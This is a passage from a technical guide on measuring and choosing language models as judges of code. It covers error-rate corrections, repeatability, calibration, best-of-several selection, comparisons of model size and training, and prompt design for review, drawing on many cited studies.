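true pass rate = (accept rate − FA) / (1 − FR − FA)
```

The second line is the first one solved for the pass rate. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proposes it for language-model judges. When the example judge accepts 73.8% of the runs, the estimated pass rate is (0.738 − 0.36) / 0.42, or 90%.

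Without the correction, this judge's accept rate ranges only from 36%, when every run fails, to 78%, when every run succeeds. It overstates true pass rates below 62% and understates higher ones. It also multiplies the differences between agents by J, which is 0.42 here, so two agents with true pass rates of 60% and 70% would appear only 4.2 points apart.

Correcting the estimate stretches the errors back out by the same factor, along with any mistakes in the two error rates. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate θ:

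```
variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·FA(1 − FA)/m₀ + θ²·FR(1 − FR)/m₁ ] / J²
```

Here p is the accept rate on n runs, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of faulty and correct labelled items used to measure the error rates. With 1,000 runs and 100 labelled items of each kind, the 90% estimate in the example has an interval of about ±19 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false rejection rate, because most of the runs are successes. Labelling 175 correct items and 25 faulty ones instead would narrow the interval to about ±15 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten items of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

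Someone with time to label 200 items could instead check 200 of the agent's runs directly, without using the judge. For a 90% pass rate, that gives an interval of about ±4 points. Lee and colleagues work out when a judge beats this. If the judge's two error rates are equal, both must be below about 15% when the pass rate is 50%, the most favourable case, and below about 7% when it is 90%. None of the seven judges they tested on comparisons from Chatbot Arena met this condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

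So the correction is useful mainly when old labels can be reused for many new evaluations. That works if the error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that a change in the base rate does no harm, since FR and FA are each calculated within one class. But a change in the kind of item can change them. Suppose the example judge falsely accepts 60% of an agent's faulty patches, because they are subtler than the short programs used to measure its errors. If half the patches are correct, the judge accepts 69% of them all, and the formula with the old FA of 36% gives a pass rate of 79%. The true pass rate is 50%, so the corrected estimate is further off than the uncorrected one.

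*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions, and Gemma 4 31B judged the answers. The judge's J was 0.53 on Qwen's answers but only 0.18 on Gemma 3's. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw accept rates put it 11.5 points behind. The formula with one shared set of error rates put it 21.8 points behind, with a 95% interval from 11.7 to 34.1. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed this confident mistake but made the interval too wide to be useful.

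An alternative method, PPI++, did better. It starts from the share of correct answers in a hand-labelled sample from the model being tested, then adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's accept rates on the full set and on the sample. The fraction shrinks as the judge gets worse, so a useless judge adds little error. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but its estimated lead of 13.7 points was too large.

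Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing error rates. A large difference in J is a clear warning against sharing them, but sharing can mislead even when the difference is small. On mathematics questions the two values were close (0.64 and 0.67), yet the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 5.7 points when the models were practically level. Error rates measured on short public programs are therefore a poor basis for correcting results on an agent's patches. A labelled sample of that agent's own patches is much safer.

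### Repeatability

A judge may also give different verdicts on the same item. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked this for agent work in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, Agent World Model, builds simulated applications in which agents practise tasks. A judge reads the agent's trajectory and a report on how the application's database changed, then decides whether the agent completed the task. They had three models judge each of 100 trajectories five times.

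| | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict all five times | 90.8% | 82.0% | 76.3% |
| Two runs on one trajectory agree | 95.5% | 91.8% | 88.1% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.891 | 0.826 | 0.728 |

Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two verdicts per item. The first two rows describe the same verdicts, but 88% agreement sounds much better than Qwen giving inconsistent verdicts on almost a quarter of the trajectories. When Qwen had to choose among four outcomes instead of two, it was consistent on 69.5%. Qwen is also much larger than a small language model, so these figures are weak evidence of how a local judge would perform.

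Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge is reliable enough to provide training rewards. The check supports only part of that conclusion, because it had no correct labels. A judge that accepted every trajectory would have scored 100% in the first two rows.

Small judges can be consistent and wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B score 300 short texts three times each. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the texts, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average ratings of nine people, and were 23 and 10 points too high on a 100-point scale. The texts came from GPT-2, a very weak model, and weren't code.

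*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a similar pattern for judges that pick the better of two answers. On one benchmark, Qwen 3 8B was more repeatable than Claude Opus 4.6, with a coefficient of 0.992 against 0.958. But swapping the order of the two answers changed Qwen's verdict on 18.9% of the items and Opus's on 3.8%. Repeating the question in the same order cannot detect this error. On a harder benchmark, swapping changed Qwen's verdict on 36.7% of the items.

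Repeatability also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of each token. For 11 judges of student essays, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) attributes between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats to temperature. Lowering it made the scores steadier but did not make the judges any less harsh or lenient. Results also differ between studies. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), a Qwen 3 model gave the same judgment across three runs for only 61.3% of items from the benchmark on which Qwen 3 8B had scored 0.992.

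A low overall rate of changed verdicts can hide a much higher rate for one kind of verdict. Farrag's reviewers happened to answer 3,341 requests twice and changed their verdict only 2.6% of the time. But of 167 initial rejections of programs labelled correct, 28 (17%) became acceptances the second time. Repeating a request is therefore most informative after a rejection.

Taking a majority vote over several runs reduces random errors but reinforces systematic ones. If a judge has a 30% chance of getting an item wrong on each independent run, the majority of three runs is wrong 22% of the time. If the chance is 90%, the majority is wrong 97% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses measured flip rates to recommend how many runs to use. This controls how much randomness remains but doesn't show whether the stable answer is right.

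### Unreadable answers

Some answers contain no clear verdict. The model may run out of tokens, answer "it depends" or ignore the requested format. A program has to extract the verdict, and its rules can affect the error rates. Farrag's strict parser accepted a line that contained only YES or NO, or the phrase "Answer: YES" or "Answer: NO". Jin and Chen's original parser took the first YES or NO anywhere in the text. The two parsers gave different results on 28 of 30,597 answers, and neither was clearly better. When a model read those 28 answers, its verdict matched the strict parser's on 13 and the original parser's on 11, and it labeled 4 unclear. Small models that follow formats less reliably could produce many more answers that parsers read differently.

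Leaving unreadable answers out of the calculation can make a judge look more accurate than it is if it fails to answer mostly on hard items. Suppose it sees 100 correct programs, accepts 70, rejects 20 and gives no readable verdict on 10. Its false rejection rate is 22% of the readable answers. In use, the rate could be anywhere from 20% to 30%, depending on what happens to the other ten. It is 30% if the surrounding system blocks every change that has no verdict. In Farrag's comparison of prompts, the difference was almost the same whether missing verdicts counted as rejections (5.6 points) or acceptances (5.4 points).

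### Confidence

A judge can attach a confidence to each verdict, either by stating a number or through the probability of its answer token. The confidence is calibrated if verdicts given at 80% turn out to be right about 80% of the time. To measure this, sort the verdicts into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

```
calibration error = Σ (share of verdicts in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|
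```

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared three measures of GPT-5's confidence when it chose between two chatbot answers: a self-rating from 1 to 5, token probabilities, and a probability the model stated when asked. Stated probabilities had an average calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities. It is unclear whether stated probabilities would also be better calibrated when a small model judges code.

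Calibration measured on a test set doesn't hold when the base rate changes. In the running example, a confidence of 87% in every rejection would be calibrated when 70% of the items are faulty, but far too high when 10% are. Ranking the verdicts by confidence can still show which to check first.

A judge's least confident verdicts can be passed to a stronger judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested this with models that return only probabilities for the permitted answers. On most of the sets where the answer was a grade on a scale, low confidence did indicate likely errors. But using a second judge for the doubtful cases improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with ideal thresholds, because the second judge tended to be wrong about the same items. Before building such a system, it is worth checking how often the second judge is right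 when the first is wrong.

### Choosing the best of several

When a judge picks one program from several candidates, only their ranking matters, so it can choose well even if it would reject them all. Conversely, a judge that rejects most attempts at hard tasks and accepts most attempts at easy ones could have decent overall error rates but be unable to tell two attempts at the same task apart.

Landesberg measured this second failure. GPT-5 scored four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Across all answers, the correlation with the reference scores was 0.47, but among answers to the same prompt it was 0.27. Landesberg summarises the practical effect as recovery:

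```
recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice)
         / (quality of best choice − quality of random choice)
```

GPT-5's recovery was 21%. Ties were a large part of the problem, since two answers to the same prompt received the same score 67% of the time. In a separate test, asking directly which of two candidates was better raised recovery from 21% to 61%, though that test included some very easy pairs.

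In the running example, a yes/no verdict is of limited use for choosing among candidates. Suppose one of four candidates is correct, the judge's errors are independent, and the system picks at random among the accepted candidates, or among all four if the judge accepts none. The system then picks the correct program 47% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess, which is a recovery of 29%. Confidence scores could improve on this by breaking ties, but only if they rank attempts at the same task correctly. The test set should therefore contain several attempts at each task, both correct and faulty, and the results should include recovery within tasks alongside the two error rates.

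## Choosing a model: size, generation and training on problem solving

Most small models judge code poorly unless trained to do it. In their 2025 study, Crupi and colleagues had eight models judge 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions and compared the verdicts with test results. People wrote some of the functions, and the same eight models wrote the rest. GPT-4-turbo did best, but its Cohen's kappa was only 0.21 on Java and 0.10 on Python. The three models with up to 7 billion parameters scored no higher than 0.08 in either language with any of the four prompts. DeepSeek Coder 1.3B accepted 82% of the correct Java functions and 79% of the faulty ones, so its approval was almost no evidence that a function worked.

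GPT-4-turbo also tended to err towards accepting code in Java and towards rejecting it in Python. On Java it accepted half of the faulty functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones, while on Python it accepted 35% of the faulty functions and rejected 54% of the correct ones. Error rates measured in one language are therefore a weak guide to those in another.

### Untrained small models on short functions

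The 2026 study by Crupi and colleagues tested newer models before training them as judges. The false rejection rates for Llama and Gemma in this table are estimates, calculated from each model's kappa and false acceptance rate on the assumption that 30% of the programs are correct.

| Model | False acceptance | False rejection | Kappa | Kappa with two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 0.5B | same verdict for every program | | 0.00 | 0.00 |
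| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 36% | 22% | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | about 27% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | about 7% | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 23% | 16% | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Below 5 billion parameters, size was a poor guide to how well a model judged. Gemma was the largest of the four small models, but it accepted nearly everything. The best of them, Qwen2.5 Coder 3B, is specialized for code, while Llama and Gemma are general models. That may explain its lead, though one specialized model isn't enough to tell.

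The last column shows the results with two worked examples in the prompt. For each program, the researchers showed the judge the most similar program from their training data, along with its label. If they had a program for the same task with the opposite label, they added that too. These examples could hardly be more relevant, but kappa changed by at most 0.04, and it fell for two of the small models.

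Newer models probably account for only part of the improvement over 2025. The earlier study used only CoderEval, whose functions often depend on other code in their projects. About three-quarters of the tasks in the later one came from HumanEval and MBPP, where the task is to write a short, self-contained function. Small models also wrote all the programs, and their mistakes may be easier to spot than a strong coding agent's.

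### Why some small judges score almost 90%

Laddha and colleagues report much higher scores. They tested 16 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on two models' answers to 32,412 questions, so each judge gave 64,824 verdicts per setting. The best judge, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), agreed with the labels 89.55% of the time, and Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) agreed 88.22% of the time.

These results don't contradict those on code, because the questions were on mathematics, science and general reasoning, and the judge was given the correct answer and told to check only whether the final answers matched. Laddha and colleagues describe judging without a reference as "a distinct, harder task".

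The mix of answers also inflates the accuracy figures. About 68% of the answers were correct, so a judge that called every answer correct would have scored about 68%. When they had to give a verdict immediately, Qwen3-0.6B scored 67.9% and Llama 3.2 1B scored 43.2%. On both code and general questions, then, the smallest models did no better than a judge that always gives the same verdict when they had to answer immediately.

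Even the best judges accepted many wrong answers. In the top three, 60 to 65% of errors came from accepting a wrong answer. Only about a third of the answers were wrong, which implies that Phi-4 accepted roughly 20% of the wrong answers and rejected roughly 6% of the correct ones.

Some of those errors may come from wrong labels. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, six Phi-4 and Qwen3 judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% after reasoning. A program had produced the labels by extracting the chosen letter from the answering model's text, and mistakes in that step would limit all six judges to a similar score. Laddha and colleagues instead attribute the low scores to the common sense that the questions demand, but the judges were given the correct letter, and it would be surprising if six different models lacked the necessary common sense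 on almost the same share of questions.

### Size matters less than generation

In the same experiment, the newer Qwen3-1.7B scored 84.1% with immediate verdicts, ahead of the older but larger Qwen2.5-3B (77.7%) and Qwen2.5-7B (77.5%). When the judges could reason first, Qwen2.5-7B caught up, scoring 86.6% to Qwen3-1.7B's 86.0%. Within Qwen3, scores for immediate verdicts rose by 20 points as model size increased from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but by only 2 more from 4 to 14 billion.

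*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best comparison of this kind for code. It gave 26 judges a programming problem with a pair of candidate answers, one correct and one faulty, and asked which was correct. The 5,352 pairs came from 1,055 recent contest problems. The candidates were complete programs in some pairs, and repairs to a broken program or single test cases in others. The judges saw no reference solution. Each judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, and a random guess would be right 50% of the time.

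| Judge | Programs | Repairs | Tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 58.9% | 61.3% | 51.5% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.4% | 73.6% | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.9% | 75.1% | 67.3% | 72.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.1% |

Qwen3-8B beat a previous-generation code model with four times as many parameters. It also beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which averaged 59.1%. Going from 8 to 14 billion parameters helped mainly with tests, and going from 14 to 32 billion added about one point overall.

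The Qwen3 judges differ from Qwen2.5-Coder in generation, but they also wrote a reasoning trace before answering, which Qwen2.5-Coder was not built to do at length. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares the same small Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off. They were more accurate with it on, though the tasks were general and not specific to code. Part of Qwen3's advantage on code may therefore come from the trace.

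Which model wrote the code affected accuracy more than the size of the judge did. When shown only the code, without the surrounding explanation, Qwen3-8B chose correctly in 81% of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 60% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all the programs in that test, Qwen3-32B was less than 3 percentage points more accurate than Qwen3-8B. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier studies that code judges' verdicts depend on the model, the form of the task and the prompt.

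Choosing between two programs is also easier than judging one. Jiang and colleagues had some judges score each program on its own, from 1 to 5, and then compared the two scores. Qwen3-14B gave the correct program the higher score in 45.5% of the pairs, the lower score in 7.6%, and the same score in 46.9%. A reviewer of a single change has no second version to compare it with, so the averages in the table overstate how accurately a judge would do that job.

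### Solver training from the same starting point

The effect of solver training on judging is easiest to see in models that share a starting point. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by training Qwen2.5-14B to imitate the answers of its much larger R1 model. Three other judges in *CodeJudgeBench* are further-trained versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. RM-R1-14B was trained to judge, while DeepCoder-14B and AceReason-Nemotron-14B were trained to solve problems. DeepCoder-14B's extra training was in code generation, and Jiang and colleagues describe its coding performance as comparable to OpenAI's o3-mini. Nvidia trained AceReason-Nemotron-14B by reinforcement learning, first on mathematics and then on coding.

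| | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | DeepCoder-14B | AceReason-Nemotron-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two programs | 64.2% | 65.9% | 72.9% |
| Choosing between two repairs | 69.0% | 68.5% | 74.2% |
| Choosing between two tests | 61.0% | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Average | 64.7% | 66.0% | 73.9% |
| Scoring programs separately, with a tie counted as half | 54.1% | 55.2% | 64.7% |
| Correct program beats every faulty one, Gemini 2.5 Pro's code | 26.2% | 21.5% | 29.9% |
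| Correct program beats every faulty one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code | 52.2% | 49.4% | 61.1% |

AceReason is the clearest sign that training a model to solve problems can make it a better judge of code. It gained 9 points on average, and about as much when it scored each program on its own. DeepCoder gained hardly anything, and in the last two rows it did worse than the model it came from, so a model can become a strong programmer without becoming a noticeably better judge. These figures are based on at most 1,055 separate problems, so a difference of one or two points could easily be chance.

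Jiang and colleagues' test probably favoured good solvers, because they prompted each judge to write its own solution first and then compare the candidates with it. A model that solves more contest problems will more often have a correct solution to compare with. The gain is still real, but it may not carry over to a judge that answers straight away, or to a change in a large codebase that the judge couldn't have written itself.

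The last two rows show a stricter test, in which a judge got credit only if it preferred a correct program to all the faulty ones among five attempts at the same problem. AceReason had a higher average than Qwen3-14B in the simpler test, but here it scored lower than Qwen3-14B, which got 37.2% on Gemini's code and 65.2% on Claude's. Jiang and colleagues think that AceReason's preference for one position in the prompt caused this, since a judge with such a bias is likely to get at least one of several comparisons wrong.

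Training a model on another model's answers can also improve some kinds of judging and worsen others. DeepSeek trained a version of Qwen3-8B on the answers of a later R1 model. That version was about as good as the original Qwen3-8B at choosing between two programs (71.6% against 71.2%) and 9 points better at choosing between tests. But when it scored programs separately, it gave the faulty program the higher score in 30.8% of pairs and the correct one the higher score in 32.5%. For the original, those figures were 9.7% and 38.7%. Testing only the choice between two programs would have made the two models look equally good as judges.

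### The Phi models

Laddha and colleagues tested two ordinary Phi models and their reasoning versions. The first column of figures gives accuracy on the eight sets of questions when the judge could reason before giving its verdict. The other two give the correlation between the judge's scores and reference scores for news summaries (SummEval) and chatbot conversations (MT-Bench).

| Judge | Correct or wrong | Summaries | Conversations |
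|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 87.17% | 0.520 | 0.215 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 88.24% | 0.479 | 0.570 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 88.75% | 0.489 | 0.500 |
| Phi-4-mini | 87.61% | 0.375 | 0.073 |
| Phi-4-mini-Reasoning | 83.32% | 0.325 | 0.372 |

For yes/no verdicts, reasoning training was associated with a small gain in the large model and a loss of more than 4 points in the small one. Unreadable answers explain at most 1.5 points of that loss. Nearly all of the net loss came from the mathematics questions, where one would expect reasoning training to help most. The training may have had little to add there because the judge already had the correct answer and only needed to compare the answer being judged with it.

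The pairs give little evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning alone. According to Jiang and colleagues, Microsoft trained Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus on worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning, emphasizing mathematics, science and coding, so the gap between it and Phi-4 reflects both kinds of training. If Phi-4-Reasoning is the same model without the reinforcement learning, that step added only 0.5 points. Almost nine-tenths of the difference came from GSM-Plus, which has eight altered versions of each of 1,319 school mathematics questions, so the evidence for it is weaker than the total of 64,824 verdicts suggests.

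The reasoning versions also always write a long trace, and Laddha and colleagues ran them with some randomness but ran the ordinary models with none. Such settings affect scores. The same Qwen3-14B model scored 1.6 points lower when it reasoned than when it answered directly, a difference as large as the gap between Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus.

The ranking changed on conversations, where Phi-4-Reasoning came first of the 16 judges and Phi-4 ninth. The small reasoning model also scored far higher than its ordinary version. Laddha and colleagues conclude that grading quality requires different abilities from checking an answer, and that reasoning helps with grading. But Phi-4 came first on the summaries, which are also a grading task.

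The reference scores for the 1,600 summaries came from human experts, while those for the conversations came from two much larger language models. Phi-4-Reasoning may just grade more like large models do. There were also only 80 conversations, so the 95% interval is about 0 to 0.41 for the correlation of 0.215 and about 0.40 to 0.70 for the correlation of 0.570. The reversal is probably real for this test, but it is a weak reason to pick a reasoning model for grading review comments that developers will read.

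### When a better solver is a better checker

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the same 15 models solve problems and check answers. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model attempted each of 4,444 problems 64 times. The study measured a model's solving skill by its share of correct attempts, and a problem's difficulty by the average share across all the models. Each model then judged samples of its own and the others' answers without seeing the correct answer. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language, but not code.

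Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking solutions, but the size of the improvement depended on the problem's difficulty. Checking improved steadily with solving skill on medium problems, while extra skill made little difference on easy ones. On hard problems, checking improved only after the judge's solving skill reached a certain level.

False rejections became more common as the problems got harder, while false acceptances showed no clear trend with difficulty. False acceptances became more common when stronger models wrote the programs, because their mistakes are harder to notice. A judge tested on small models' programs will therefore probably accept a larger share of a leading coding agent's faulty changes than its test results suggest.

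Zhou and colleagues also found cases where GPT-4o was no more useful as a checker than Qwen2.5-7B. They measured usefulness as the increase in the share of correct answers once the judge had discarded those it rejected. If a share p of the answers is correct to begin with, the increase is:

```
gain = p(1 − FR) / [p(1 − FR) + (1 − p)·FA] − p
```

Suppose a judge rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. If half of the answers are correct to begin with, keeping only those it accepts raises the share of correct answers by 23 percentage points. A better judge that accepts only 15% of wrong answers, but still rejects 20% of correct ones, raises it by 34 points. If 90% are correct to begin with, the gains are only 6 and 8 points. A strong author leaves so little to improve that the two judges look almost the same.

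That measure can be misleading for code review. In the 90% case, 4% of the changes the weaker judge accepts are faulty, compared with 2% for the better judge. A team that merges whatever the judge accepts would merge half as many faulty changes with the better judge, even though the gain differs by only 2 points.

The choice of model family may also matter. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) separates the roles of solver and verifier, each filled by a language model that reasons before it answers. Zhou and colleagues mention a study by Lu and colleagues in which checking worked particularly well when the solver and verifier came from different families. If that holds for code, a team whose coding agent runs on a Qwen model should include at least one judge from another family among its candidates.

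### Confident answers in place of "I don't know"

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that solver training can also turn abstentions into confident errors. One reason to expect this is that the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess can raise the model's reward but never lower it. If a wrong answer scored −1 and an abstention 0, guessing would raise the expected reward only when the model had a better than even chance of being right.

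Tu and colleagues tested related models on factual questions and counted how many questions each model left without a usable answer. They also compared the models' accuracy and calibration error on the questions that all the models in a group had attempted.

| Model | No answer | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| 14B after imitation of R1 | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
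| 14B with reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| 32B after imitation of R1 | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B with reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |

The abstentions disappeared, but accuracy on the shared questions didn't improve. At an accuracy of about 10%, a calibration error of 0.69 means the model could be around 80% confident on average.

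But the table doesn't show that reinforcement learning was responsible. Imitation alone removed more than 90% of the abstentions, and the models trained by reinforcement learning were slightly better calibrated than those trained only by imitation. In a third group, DeepSeek-R1 left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for DeepSeek-V3, and was both more accurate and better calibrated. Tu and colleagues accept that the problem isn't unique to reinforcement learning, though they cite other studies in which refusals fell sharply after it. The safer conclusion is that reasoning training, whether by imitation or reinforcement learning, can make a model less likely to abstain.

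This experiment did not involve judging code, so the size of the effect on a code reviewer is unknown. Someone choosing a judge can easily check for it by adding items that can't be decided from what the judge sees, such as a function whose description leaves out the rule it has to follow, and allowing "uncertain" as a verdict. A judge that confidently accepts or rejects most of these items will probably do the same with real changes that it can't assess.

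### Comparing a shortlist

None of these studies covers the current small models, so their rankings can't show which of those models to choose. Newer small models have tended to judge better than older ones of the same size, so the latest generation is a sensible place to start. The differences between sizes and between families need to be measured again for the current models.

Published problem-solving scores are a limited guide even to how well a model solves problems. Tu and colleagues reran several models under the same conditions, averaging each model's score over 32 attempts per question. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, AceReason-Nemotron-14B scored 77.3%, close to the 78.6% in its own report. Open-RS3, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, scored 30.9%, compared with the 46.7% its developers had reported.

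Models can also score well on old benchmarks by remembering the problems. When shown only the first 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-32B correctly answered 60% of the problems in MATH-500 but only 3.3% of those in the newer AIME 2025.

A labelled set of fifty correct and fifty faulty programs is enough to rule out the worst candidates, such as the untrained Qwen2.5 Coder 0.5B, which gives nearly everything the same verdict. Telling two decent judges apart takes many more programs. If the judges disagree on 15% of the correct programs and their underlying false rejection rates differ by 5 percentage points, a paired comparison needs about 460 correct programs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing false acceptance rates takes a similar number of faulty programs.

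Picking the best of many models on one test set also tends to make the winner look better than it is, because it won partly by luck. Suppose ten judges all have an underlying false rejection rate of 20%, and each is measured on 200 correct programs. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will appear to have a rate of about 16%. Real judges share many of their errors, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. The winner's error rates should therefore be measured on a second set of programs that wasn't used to choose it.

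## Setting up the review: instructions, reasoning length, test results and panels

After shortlisting models, a team has to decide what to ask them for, how long to let them reason, what evidence to show them and whether to combine their verdicts. These choices can greatly change a model's error rates, and a setting that improves one model's judgments can worsen another's.

Models differ widely even when the setup is identical. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 models the same prompt and 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each pair had a correct module and a faulty one, and the models saw one module at a time. They rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, while 11 of the 12 accepted no more than 3.5% of the faulty ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected only 1.8% of the correct modules, while Gemma 4 31B, which fits on a workstation when compressed,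 rejected 39%. Models rejected correct modules because they misapplied Verilog's rules, objected to legal syntax, or invented requirements about timing and style.

### A verdict alone, or an explanation and a fix as well

Jin and Chen found that asking models to explain a rejection and correct the code, as well as give a verdict, made them reject more correct code. Across five models and three benchmarks, the false rejection rate averaged 41.9% with a verdict alone and 60.7% with the added explanation and correction. The false acceptance rate fell from 11.5% to 7.9%.

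Farrag repeated the experiment in November 2026, using low-cost models from six vendors to review the 1,036 Python and Java programs that had passed the label audit. The last column compares verdicts on the same programs, so it can differ slightly from the difference between the two rates.

| False rejection | Verdict only | With explanation and fix | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 1.9% | 5.2% | 3.3 |
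| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 7.6% | 11.7% | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.3% | 14.6% | 6.4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 10.1% | 18.4% | 8.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.8% | 18.6% | 7.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.8% | 27.4% | 2.6 |
| All six | 10.6% | 16.0% | 5.4 |

An explanation without a fix gave 14.0%. False acceptance stayed near 1% throughout. On the adjudicated labels, the rise was from 3.7% to 5.9%.

The rise was much smaller than in the original study, and better labels don't explain the difference. When scored in the original way on the original programs, the false rejection rate of Farrag's reviewers still rose only from 14.9% to 20.3%. The models, their sampling settings and the way they were accessed all changed between the studies, so it's hard to tell which change mattered. The relative increases were similar, since the longer request multiplied false rejections by 1.37 in the new study and 1.45 in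 the original.

All six of Farrag's reviewers ran on vendors' services, and they need not be small enough to run locally. For local models, the best evidence is the two open models that Jin and Chen tested. These are their error rates on HumanEval:

| | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, false rejection | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, false acceptance | 17.1% | 6.7% | 6.1% |
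| Mistral Small 3.1 24B, false rejection | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B, false acceptance | 6.7% | 14.6% | 4.9% |

With the longest request, Llama became a worse judge as well as a stricter one, and its Youden's J fell from 0.26 to 0.10. Mistral's fell from 0.57 to 0.46. Farrag's results also suggest that the longer request affects weaker models more. When the models had to explain and fix, the share of correct programs rejected rose by only 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5, against 7.8 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Two Qwen models showed a similar gap.

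In return, developers get explanations and fixes that are usually correct. When Farrag's reviewers correctly rejected a faulty program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the task's tests. On the two strongest test suites, the figure was 85.1%. According to model judges, 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted defect. Farrag estimates that for every 100 programs, of which 10 are faulty, the longer request adds about two false rejections and yields about nine working fixes.

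Weaker reviewers may give much worse explanations. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty Verilog modules but correctly explained only 41%. Mahmud had models check the explanations, and a person reviewed every one they marked as a false claim.

Fixes can also break working programs. Farrag's reviewers proposed 406 fixes for programs labelled correct, and 17.5% of the edited programs failed their tests or didn't run. Leaving out programs that later proved defective raises the share to 28.9%, but leaves only 121 fixes.

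A false acceptance rate near 1% may be too optimistic for real work, because most of the defects in these programs were planted. On 42 circuit designs, Mahmud compared real bugs from code-generating models with bugs made by changing a single operator. The 12 reviewers missed 5.6% of the real bugs and 1.8% of the artificial ones.

### Using the fix to check the rejection

Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that models gave for 4,190 false rejections. Nearly half were claims that the logic was wrong, often with no example of an input that would make the code fail. Another 14% were based on requirements that the task didn't contain, and 13% were claims of errors at boundaries. Some of the claims were probably true, given how many defects Farrag later found in programs labelled correct.

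When a judge rejects a program and proposes a fix, the fix can be used to test the rejection. Jin and Chen's filter runs the original program and the fixed one on the available tests and on inputs written by a model. It overturns the rejection if both programs behave identically, or if the fixed one fails where the original succeeds.

In Farrag's rerun on Python programs, this cut false rejection from 12.5% to 8.6% and raised false acceptance from 0.8% to 1.2%. Using only the examples printed in the requirement worked about as well as using hidden tests.

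In 82 of the rejections that the filter kept, the fix and the supposedly correct program gave different outputs on some input. The requirement supported the fix's output in 57 of them, so the filter correctly kept most of these rejections. The filter needs an environment that can run the code.

There is little reason to ask for a fix if a script uses only the verdict, but a fix may be worth the extra false alarms if a developer will read the review. Asking for only a verdict first, and for a diagnosis after a rejection, might combine the advantages of both approaches, but Farrag notes that this is untested.

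### Reasons before the verdict

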